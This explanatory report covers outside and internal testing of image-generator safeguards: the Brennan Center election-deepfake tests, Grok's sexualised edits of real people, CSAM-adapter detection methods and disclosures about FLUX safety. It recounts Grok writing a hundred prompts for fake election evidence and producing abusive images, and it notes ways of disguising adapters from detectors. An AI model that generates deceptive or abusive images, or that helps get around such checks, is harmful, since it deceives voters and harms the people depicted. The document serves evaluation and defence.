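Runway uses nearly the same order of checks as OpenAI. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, explains that the company scans the prompt and any uploaded image or video, generates the result if they pass, and scans the result before showing it. The article is mainly about models Runway is preparing that generate video live. This order no longer works for them because viewers see each moment before anyone can check the complete video.

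Runway sends frames to a fast classifier during the stream and stops the video if the classifier finds a problem, with a target of less than half a second. It then checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that is harmless by itself may be harmful in context. The user can still see a harmful moment before the stream stops. OpenAI can avoid this for a still picture by making the user wait for the final check.

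## Outside tests of commercial generators in 2026: the Brennan Center and Grok

OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images come from its own tests. In 2026, outsiders with only ordinary user access tested six image generators on election deception and checked whether the chatbot Grok had stopped making sexualised edits of real people.

### Fake evidence of election fraud

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran its first study between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the researchers began with text, presenting six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. All six rejected the claims, even under pressure, but the image tests went much worse.

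In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, one of the study's seven co-authors, describes how the team got its prompts. The team chose false stories that recur across elections, such as stuffed ballot boxes, and asked chatbots for a hundred prompts that would produce supporting "evidence" in any image tool. Most of the chatbots refused, but Grok wrote all hundred. At first it added a remark that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity, but in a later run it wrote the prompts without the remark.

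Norden said every tool then created "at least a decent number" of deceptive images and other media. The results included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a forged federal memo that put the number of ineligible voters in the millions, and a fake raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools added convincing details that nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials.

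Norden and Ahmed describe the results through examples and phrases like "a decent number", but don't give the share of prompts that each system fulfilled. Their accounts show that the safeguards of all six generators failed, but not which failed most often.

A failure rate would also require a definition of failure, because many responses fell between a refusal and a convincing fake. Runway drew a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed considers this a poor safeguard because the change was easy to undo. ChatGPT's slower mode would draw a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, while the fast mode drew one without the label. Counting every picture as a failure would include Runway's harmless version, so it makes more sense to record refusals, harmless substitutes and deceptive pictures separately.

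### What had changed by October

The researchers ran their image prompts again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only OpenAI showed real safety improvements. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two other companies had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed little.

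| System | First round | October |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons in response to election fraud prompts |
| Gemini | Visible watermark | No visible watermark, more realistic pictures |
| Meta AI | Refused to draw a fake executive order on mail voting | Drew it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Fake election material | Little change |

The evidence for these rows varies in strength. Ahmed says ChatGPT consistently produced cartoons, so that result is based on a pattern across prompts. OpenAI had also closed the gap between its two modes, since the fast one now drew the memo as a cartoon and the slow one refused to draw it.

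The Meta AI result comes from a single prompt, so the change from refusal to compliance may be due to chance. If a system refuses a prompt half the time, one in four pairs of attempts will produce a refusal followed by a picture, even if the filter has not changed.

The loss of Gemini's visible watermark is a different kind of problem, since a watermark does not stop anyone from making a picture. A digital watermark remained that software can detect but voters can't see.

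The comparison also covers entire products, not just their filters. OpenAI released its Images 2.0 generator in April, during the first study, and Images 2.5 in September, before the retest. The improvement could have come from the new model, the checks around it, or both.

Norden said the Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published the first results, and that "so far everybody has been receptive".

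### An 80% failure rate for the same company

Less than a week after the Brennan Center published its retest, NewsGuard reported a much worse result for OpenAI in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). In its test, OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In OpenAI's own September test, 0.35% of political prompts led to an unsafe picture.

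All three results can be correct. The Brennan Center used prompts about election fraud, while NewsGuard used prompts about candidates. OpenAI counted only pictures that violated its own policy, and a picture can spread a false claim without violating that policy. To dispute the 80%, a company would have to argue about which pictures its policy should forbid.

The precision of a figure like 80% depends on the number of attempts. If it came from 8 failures in 10, the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 80 failures in 100, the range would be 71% to 87%. In either case, chance could not explain the difference from 0.35%.

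The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, did publish the details needed to judge its earlier test. In March 2024 it gave 40 prompts about the US presidential election to each of four tools: Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. The tools generated election disinformation in 41% of the 160 attempts, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The appendices include all 40 prompts and the method, so anyone could repeat the test on a later model.

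### Grok and the edited photographs

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had it alter photographs of real women and children to undress them and put them in sexual poses, and Grok's X account posted the results publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that some pictures also showed children suffering physical harm.

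Because much of this happened in public, researchers could study Grok's output without prompting it. The research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who presented as women. That works out to about 43% of all the images.

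The sample was large enough to keep random error small, but "minimal attire" is not a legal category, and it covers both edits of strangers' photographs and swimsuit pictures that users requested of themselves. The posts also came from one holiday week when the trend was spreading, so they don't represent Grok's usual output. Because the sample included only public posts, it missed pictures that people made in private conversations with Grok.

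To turn a share into a total, researchers label a random sample and multiply by the number of images in the whole collection. Suppose they find 100 pictures of children in a sample of 20,000, drawn from 4 million. The estimate would be

(100 / 20,000) × 4,000,000 = 20,000.

Random variation alone would give a range of roughly 16,000 to 24,000. Labelling mistakes can matter as much. If the labeller mistook 1 adult in 1,000 for a child, about 20 of the 100 pictures would be errors, and the estimate would be 4,000 too high.

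These numbers are invented, but the real total is similar. Vergnolle cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate as finding that Grok generated, and X spread, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Courts and organisations that may lawfully examine such material would have to determine whether each image meets the legal definition.

### What X said it had fixed

Musk said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) quotes him as adding, "If that happens, we fix the bug immediately". But Vergnolle describes simple text requests, which are very different from hacking.

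By the following morning, X had announced measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, but they had two large gaps. According to Taylor Wessing, the change reportedly applied to Grok's public posts but not to the Grok Assistant, another way to use the same chatbot on X. The change also depended on the user's location. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop the "undressing" of real people in places where it is illegal.

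Almost immediately after the claim, on the morning of 15 January, reports suggested that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user stated that the person had not consented. The article does not give the number of attempts.

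A small test can be enough to disprove X's claim that its measures prevented such edits, because one confirmed counterexample shows that they did not always do so. But a few counterexamples can't show whether the measures cut the number of edits by 10% or by 99%. Measuring the reduction would require running the same prompts before and after the change, or counting public posts from both periods. A fall in public posts could still mean that people had moved to the Assistant.

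In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This shows what the site hosted, but without knowing when the images were made, we can't tell whether the generator's filters had improved since January. Clubic also reports that SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

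### The British and European investigations

Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its changes, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. In February, Ofcom also explained the limits of the UK's Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. The investigation concerns X's duties as a social network to protect people from illegal content, so a decision against X might not show how well Grok's filters work.

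Ofcom gave its latest findings in an update on 14 October. The News International reports that Ofcom had found some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X, and that X then changed its systems to block it for them. The rest of the investigation, which covers illegal content and how X handles reports and complaints, has reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law.

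The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content (law firm RPC, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*). The European Commission is investigating X under this law. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle treated the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week.

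### Designing a test that others can repeat

Outside testers can avoid many of the weaknesses in these cases by deciding on the prompts, the number of attempts and the definition of a failure before they begin. If they reword each refused prompt until a picture appears, they learn that failures are possible but can't calculate a meaningful failure rate.

A free search can still find weaknesses. In October 2026, security researchers at White Circle showed that they could get recent OpenAI and Google image models to produce banned images, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

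Publishing the prompts lets other people repeat a test, but it also lets a company block those exact prompts. Testers can publish half the prompts and keep the other half private for the next round. If the failure rate falls only on the published half, the company has probably blocked those prompts without fixing the underlying problem.

**Harmless controls.** Each harmful prompt needs a closely matched harmless one. For a faked scene of ballot tampering, the match could be an election worker emptying a drop box in front of observers. Without these controls, testers can't tell whether ChatGPT switched to cartoons because OpenAI made it better at recognising election deception or because it now turns any picture of a polling station into a cartoon. Turning them all into cartoons would be a nuisance for a county office that wants a realistic illustration for its voter guide.

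News stories are a good source of ordinary political requests. For a study of the 2024 US election, Jacob Shapiro and other Princeton researchers built an automated pipeline that turned headlines from prominent news outlets into image prompts, according to Princeton SPIA. The resulting paper, Greene et al. (2025), cites OpenAI's statement that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the two main parties' candidates in the month before the election. That number alone doesn't show whether the filter worked well, because it doesn't separate attempts at deception from cartoons and school projects.

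Another approach is to keep the scene fixed and change only the person in it. The Tow Center at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok allowed anything, OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restrictive, and the image generator in GPT-4o allowed about half of the people. Because the scene stays the same, a difference in results between two people is more likely to come from a rule about who they are. Repeating each request would show whether the difference was due to chance.

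**Repeated attempts.** Repeats are necessary because the starting noise is random, but ten attempts at one prompt tell a tester less than one attempt at each of ten prompts. Let m be the number of attempts per prompt and ρ the correlation between their results, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. The effective number of independent attempts is then

(number of prompts × m) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

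If testers try 100 prompts ten times each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 pictures give an estimate of the failure rate about as precise as 270 independent ones would. Testers should also report how many prompts got past the safeguards at least once, since a real user can try again. A prompt that gets past them 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts.

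**Checking the judge.** Someone has to decide which pictures count as failures. In the 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, at least two researchers had to agree that a picture was misleading, according to CNN. A larger test usually needs an automated judge, and people should label a random sample of its decisions to measure its recall and false positive rate. They can then correct the result:

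true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

If a judge with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 3% of the pictures, the true rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Roughly two thirds of the flags are wrong, so people should check every flag and a sample of the pictures the judge passed.

A result applies to one product on one date. Testers should record the mode, account type, country and, if the company shows it, model version. For Grok, the country and the way of reaching the chatbot both mattered. Testing three ways to use it in three countries, with 300 attempts per combination, would take 2,700 attempts.

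When testers check a generator again after the company announces a fix, they should use the same prompts and the same judge. Mixing the pictures from both rounds helps hide which are new, since a judge who expects an improvement may grade the later ones more generously.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a tester sends 300 harmful prompts and gets no harmful pictures. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a true rate of 1%, it is

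0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

A system that fails 1% of the time would therefore show no failures in 300 attempts about one time in 20. The highest failure rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p for which (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close approximation. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

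Comparing two systems takes many more. In OpenAI's September test, 1.64% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture with Images 2.0 and 1.09% with the main Images 2.5 model. Suppose these are the true rates and an outsider wants to detect the difference. The tester accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does, known as the power of the test. With separate random samples of prompts for each system, the number needed per system is

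n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0164 and p₂ = 0.0109,

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.0269 / 0.0000303 ≈ 7,000.

The tester would need about 14,000 pictures in total. With about 3,100 prompts per system, close to the size of OpenAI's test, the tester would have only about a 46% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both systems the same prompts, as OpenAI did, can reduce the number of pictures needed if the systems tend to fail on the same prompts.

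Large differences can be detected with far fewer prompts. By the same formula, about 20 prompts per system would be enough to distinguish an 80% failure rate from a 40% one. Small outside tests can therefore expose a safeguard that barely works, but they are poor at ranking systems that rarely fail.

### Terms of service, bans and changing products

A tester who sends hundreds of harmful prompts looks much like a user with bad intentions. Companies' terms commonly forbid requesting banned pictures or trying to get around safeguards, so an honest test can break the rules from the first prompt. The company may then suspend the account before the test ends. If the tester counts the unanswered prompts as refusals, the filter looks better than it is. Sending harmful and harmless prompts in random order at least ensures that a ban interrupts both sets equally. Some testers may be able to get permission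 in advance, but then the company knows about the test and could treat their account differently.

Companies can also change a model or filter without telling anyone, so a test that takes several weeks may combine results from two different systems. To detect this, a tester can send the same small set of prompts every day and look for a sudden change in the responses. But a refusal does not show which filter acted, so the tester may notice an update without learning what the company altered.

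The easiest way to run a large test is through an API, which lets a program send requests automatically. At one minute per prompt, sending 7,000 prompts by hand to each of two systems would take about 233 hours. But either the app or the API may have filters that the other lacks. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how accurately chatbots answered questions about news and fake images, OpenAI objected that tests through the API did not reflect the typical experience of ChatGPT users. A tester can address this objection by also sending a random sample of the prompts through the app. If the two sets of results differ clearly, the API figures don't apply to the app.

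Studies of public posts also depend on the platform's permission. In December 2025, shortly before the Grok case, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. According to the Japanese website Remember Who Did What, one of the three reasons was that X barred researchers from public data. The United States has no comparable framework requiring platforms to disclose information or assess risks, according to EconoTimes's summary of a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The institute reviewed six social networks and found that researchers had little or no access to their AI systems.

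## Testing for illegal images without making them: UK law and the MIT–Thorn method

In the outside tests of election fakes, testers requested forbidden pictures and looked at what came back. Using that method for CSAM is a crime in many countries. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), even a failed attempt to generate such a picture is illegal in the United States, whatever the tester's purpose. Developers and researchers have therefore had to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests with a harmless stand-in.

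Britain has passed a law that can give approved testers a legal defence. Researchers at MIT and Thorn have instead developed a test that produces no images.

### The British testing defence

The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who had not consented, so they could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of tools for making CSAM. On 12 November 2025, the government proposed to extend that power to all three kinds of material, as the Home Office minister set out in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

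The provisions allow a tester to investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create illegal material, or to check whether an ordinary tool can create it. The second kind of test would include testing a commercial image generator with all its filters in place.

Parliament had not yet passed the amendment when some early coverage made the change sound complete. Greenberg, for example, wrote in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the government had approved charities and technology firms to test AI systems. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, and its commencement section brought the testing provisions into force two months later.

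Those provisions let the Home Secretary or another secretary of state create the defence through regulations, but both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft first. The government must then authorise each tester. Until the regulations are made and the tester is authorised, the provisions do not protect anyone who generates an illegal picture during a test.

The Act does not list who may test. The memorandum mentions organisations with a "legitimate need" and officials in government departments. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover their costs. The regulations can also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations because, according to the Home Office, new testers need to be approved quickly.

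The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and has them removed, welcomed the plan when the government announced it. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said the plan "could be a vital step" toward making AI products safe before release. Its effect depends partly on developers, because the testing provisions do not require them to test their models or publish the results. Another part of the Act lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services. The government must report on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it has put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

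Showing that a generator rarely fails takes thousands of attempts. Even if the testing were authorised, each failure would create an abuse image that the tester would have to store securely or destroy, and that someone might have to look at.

### The United States and the European Union

The United States has no federal protection for companies or researchers who test models for CSAM, according to Tech Policy Press's *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A British authorisation would not help there, because it is a defence only to the UK offences listed in the Act. A company with staff or computers in both countries would have to consider both sets of laws.

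The legal risk also affects research that produces no images. Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to search for the inputs that would best reveal a harmful model, because the search might find inputs that lead to CSAM. They warned that a court could treat such a search as intent to generate the material.

EU countries largely set their own criminal law, within minimum rules agreed at EU level, so a tester would have to check the law in each country. The IWF has urged the EU to act on AI-generated abuse images, after finding more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

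### Small files that change a model

The MIT–Thorn method tests a particular kind of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's own weights, which can take up many gigabytes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves them alone and stores the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. With a rank of 16, the most common choice, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the adapter needs only 32,000 numbers to change all of W.

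Most adapters are harmless and teach a model a drawing style or a character. But offenders also make adapters to produce CSAM, sometimes of a particular child, and the files are easy to exchange. Users of CivitAI, a site that hosts image models, train hundreds of thousands of adapters in a month. Staff cannot test that many by generating pictures, even where such testing is legal.

Testers can't rely on the descriptions that come with adapters, because uploaders can write whatever they like in them. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) collected 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting site for *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, and only about a fifth contained a detailed record of their training.

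### How Gaussian probing works

Suriyakumar and colleagues call their method Gaussian probing. The software loads the adapter into its base model and gives the model random noise, the usual starting point for a picture, but no prompt. The model then begins to remove the noise, but the software never turns the result into an image. Instead, at each of 30 steps, it records the activations, which are the numbers that pass through chosen layers of the network.

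The software repeats this with different noise and averages the records:

Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) × Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the adapter, νⱼ is one of m samples of noise, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ stands for the activations at step t. The average Φ(Δ) describes how the model behaves with that adapter. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose purpose is known, then uses Φ(Δ) to sort new adapters into three groups: ordinary content, adult sexual content and CSAM.

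An earlier method for checking adapters without generating images needed example pictures of the subject, so it can't be used for CSAM. Gaussian probing needs only the base model and the adapter, although its developers still need some known CSAM adapters to train the classifier.

The researchers first trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and tested the probing method with three base models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and the much larger FLUX.1-dev. They compared probing with a classifier that used a compressed copy of the adapter's weights. Both did very well when the training and test adapters came from the same image collections. When they left entire collections out of training, probing did better on SDXL, but the weight-based classifier did better on the other two models.

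They still preferred probing, because the weights classifier had partly learned to recognise which collection of pictures an adapter was trained on. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, it could distinguish adapters trained on two different sets of harmless pictures, a difference unrelated to sexual content. Probing mostly could not tell them apart, which suggests that it responded to what the pictures showed.

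### What "100 percent accurate" means

For the CSAM test, the researchers used 126 adapters made to produce such material. Authorised organisations kept the files, and the researchers never possessed them. For comparison, they took around 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from CivitAI. The fourth column below, calculated from the number of adapters, gives the lowest true recall consistent with catching every one, at 95% confidence.

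| Base model | CSAM adapters | Caught | Lowest compatible recall | Ordinary adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% | 4.2% |

MIT's news article, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (Zewe), describes the method as "100 percent accurate" in identifying CSAM adapters. That figure is its recall, the share of CSAM adapters it caught, so it does not count the ordinary adapters that the method wrongly flagged or the roughly 2% to 4% of adult adapters that it labelled as CSAM. The researchers note that some of those adult adapters may have been trained on abuse images, but they did not establish how many.

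These errors would matter on a large site. Suppose a site screens 200,000 adapters and 1 in 1,000 is made for CSAM. Even if the method catches all 200, a false positive rate of 1% would add about 2,000 wrong flags, so only 9% of flags would be correct. At the 4.2% rate measured for FLUX, there would be about 8,400 wrong flags, and 2.3% of flags would be correct.

Reviewers would usually settle these cases by generating a picture, but here they would risk committing a crime. They could examine the description and sample pictures, but an uploader can fake both. In Britain, a site could eventually pass the most serious cases to an authorised tester. Elsewhere, a site may have to choose between removing many harmless adapters and leaving some dangerous ones online.

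The sample may also be less varied than its size suggests. The researchers withheld where the CSAM adapters came from and how they were verified, to avoid helping people find the files. Readers therefore can't tell whether a few people made most of the adapters. If one person's adapters were in both the training and test data, the classifier could have recognised that person's habits.

The CSAM adapters and the comparison adapters also came from different sources, and people who make different kinds of adapters train them differently. On CivitAI, adapters for adult content typically had twice the rank of ordinary ones. A classifier can use such differences as a shortcut. The test that left out entire image collections would have helped detect this, but the researchers ran it only for adult content.

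The result is still strong evidence that the method can find CSAM adapters similar to those in the sample, but the researchers say the results don't show near-perfect detection in real use. The weights classifier did much worse on the same files, probably because it had thousands of numbers per adapter and very few CSAM examples to learn from.

### Disguised adapters

To test one way of disguising an adapter, the researchers scaled the changes in every layer of about 1,000 CivitAI adapters to the same size. This removed a clue that had helped to separate adult from ordinary content. They then measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC of the weights classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of probing rose from 0.924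 to 0.943.

This rules out only one simple trick. The researchers call for tests of other tricks, and ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it privately so they can fix it before publication.

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a different method, which does not run the model at all. They describe an adapter's change to one layer in simplified form as

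ΔW = γ w aᵀ

where a is the cue that activates the change, w is what the change adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. Standard linear algebra recovers the direction of w from the weights. Changing the strength does not affect this direction, so the method also withstands rescaling.

The team used the apparent age of faces as a stand-in for CSAM. On 300 adapters trained on synthetic faces of adults, youths or children, the method had an AUROC of 0.993 for recovering the age group, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Across a wider set of 957 adapters, including some trained on images of birds, objects and landscapes, Gaussian probing did slightly better (0.986 against 0.976). Combining the two methods raised the AUROC to at least 0.993, so a hosting site might benefit from using both.

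The age detector also gave no confident age label to any of the 627 adapters unrelated to age. But the team never tested it on a CSAM adapter, and age alone can't distinguish an adapter for family portraits from one for abuse images. A site would also need to detect sexual content.

Africa and colleagues then tested 60 adapters that revealed what they had learned only when a prompt contained a particular word. The AUROC was still 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for youths, who may also be under 18. The paper compares these results with a "chance floor" of 0.33, the accuracy of guessing among three groups. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is weaker than the paper implies.

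The team also found two other ways to evade detection that were "moderately effective", but withheld the details. So someone who knows how the screening works can probably disguise an adapter to some extent. Screening would still catch uploaders who don't try to, and that may be most of them.

### Hosting sites and closed services

Both methods are best suited to sites that host models, because these sites have the adapters and can check them before anyone downloads them. The sites can't check files that offenders exchange privately. Police could use the methods to find suspicious adapters on seized computers, as Suriyakumar also suggested to Zewe.

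The 2026 Act makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. Unlike the testing provisions, this offence takes effect only on a date that ministers choose. The definition is broad enough to include an adapter, so a researcher who kept one for study could need a defence even if they never generated an image. The Act provides a defence for work to prevent or detect crime, and future testing regulations can also cover this offence.

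Gaussian probing looks for adapters trained directly on abuse images. It was not designed to detect harm that arises when someone combines several adapters, and the researchers have not yet shown that it works on a base model without an adapter. A clean result therefore doesn't show that a model cannot produce CSAM.

Outsiders cannot use either method on a closed service such as ChatGPT, because users receive pictures but have no access to the model's weights or activations. The company could run the checks itself, for example on versions of its model that customers have fine-tuned, but this would not test its prompt and output filters, which are separate programs. To measure how often illegal images get through all the filters, someone still has to send prompts and examine the results, and in Britain that will require an authorisation.

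## Checking claims about hidden models and data: commissioned tests, sealed access and proofs

Even a tester who may legally send any prompt sees only what the service returns. If a closed service doesn't produce the requested picture, there are at least four possible causes. The developer may have removed such pictures from the training data, so that the model can't draw them well, or fine-tuned the model to avoid them. The prompt check may have blocked the request, or the image check may have withheld the finished picture. The tester can't be sure of the cause from the wording of a refusal, as was the case with Copilot's notices in 2024.

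### Why prompts can't confirm that a category was removed

Suppose a company says it removed graphic violence from its training data, and a tester sends 300 prompts for violent pictures and gets none. A model trained on unfiltered data, with a good filter on its output images, could produce the same result, so the test gives no reason to believe the claim about the data.

Violent pictures would not refute the claim either, because the models trained on cleaned data in the *No Safe Dose* experiment also produced unsafe pictures.

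The later checks also make the effect of the data filter much harder to measure. Suppose that without these checks, a model would produce violent pictures in 60% of attempts if trained on unfiltered data and 20% if trained on filtered data. If the checks stop 99% of these pictures, users would see violence in only 0.6% or 0.2% of attempts. A tester would need about 20 attempts per model to tell the two apart without the checks, and about 3,900 with them. The tester would also need both models, and a company normally trains only one.

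The one exception is that if a service returns a near-exact copy of a known photograph, that photograph was almost certainly in the training data. Such a copy can disprove a company's claim that it removed every picture of a certain kind, though finding no copies doesn't prove the claim.

### What Black Forest Labs discloses about FLUX

Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some of its FLUX models and sells access to others. It has commissioned outside firms to test them before release.

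The card for one open-weight model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, describes three safety measures taken before release. The company filtered the training data for several categories of sexual material and for known CSAM, then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress abusive images. It also had outsiders try to elicit CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images. The final test used about 2,800 prompts and included other companies' models. The card reports "high resilience" but does not name the testers or give any failure rate, the share of images the data filter removed, or the filter's recall.

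Black Forest Labs says it works with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM. Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025) explains that the company became a member, which gives it access to a list of more than 2.7 million hashes. The announcement does not mention the charity's staff examining the dataset, so the company probably checks its data against the list itself. In the card for an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext, Black Forest Labs said the partnership served to filter "post-training data", which is used after the main training. The FLUX.2 card refers instead to "the training data", but outsiders can't tell whether the practice changed along with the wording.

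In February, Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) filled some of the gaps. A company called Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of five open-weight FLUX.2 models, using about 3,800 prompts in total, and people judged the pictures. According to Black Forest Labs, safety fine-tuning reduced "vulnerabilities" by 77% to 98%, and the finished models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models.

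These are all relative figures. A 98% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 1% or from 5% to 0.1%. The published chart compares each model with the worst one tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0, but the company does not give that model's failure rate or the number of prompts per model. If the 3,800 prompts were split equally among ten models, a model that failed 1% of the time would have produced about four failures, too few for a precise comparison.

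The comparison may also favour FLUX. Cinder's early results guided the fine-tuning, and Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether the final test used new prompts. If it reused old ones, the FLUX models were the only ones in the comparison fine-tuned against that test. The company also doesn't explain in its post how the testers complied with the laws against generating CSAM.

A second tester's account has similar gaps. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026), a customer case study by Alice (formerly ActiveFence), mentions hundreds of prompts and weaknesses in early versions but gives no rates. Alice does publish rates elsewhere. In November 2026 it reported that half of the outputs were unsafe when it tested 14 image generators on 1,510 adversarial prompts.

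Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's evaluation could not measure how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning. It expects the safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power an offender needs, but the fine-tuning results of Creţu and colleagues give reason to doubt this. Customers are also likely to alter these models. The October release described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) includes a base model built for fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), from 3 December, offers companies licensed weights that they can fine-tune on their own data.

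The licence for FLUX.2 dev requires anyone who runs it to use filters or manual review, and Black Forest Labs says it may check known users at random. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, which covers a smaller model, only encourages filters.

Legal disclosures add little about the data filter. EU rules require a public summary of a model's training data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) puts the FLUX 3 dataset at more than 1 billion images. Its entry on illegal content mentions "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering" and refers readers to the company's *Responsible AI Development Policy* (2025). That policy contains no figures, and the company last revised it 15 months before FLUX 3 came out. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026), an assessment by an Irish research group, gave the summary's section on data processing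 16.67% for completeness. But the EU template calls only for a general description and exempts trade secrets. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), published under a California law, covers the filtering in a single sentence.

### What a company could let a tester see

A company could give testers a log of which check stopped each request. If the testers trust the log, they could count how many requests each check stops. But a request that the prompt check refuses never reaches the image check, so the log shows how the image check performs only on requests that pass the prompt check. In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, the image check caught 87% of all violating pictures but 83% of those whose prompts had passed the prompt check. A log would have shown only the 83% figure. It also wouldn't cover the data filter, which is applied before any request arrives.

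If the company switches off the prompt and image checks, the tester can measure the model itself. Testers comparing models from different companies often lack this access. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index of language models, tests closed models through their makers' services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. These conditions reflect what a determined user could do with each, but a closed model may score better because of its filters.

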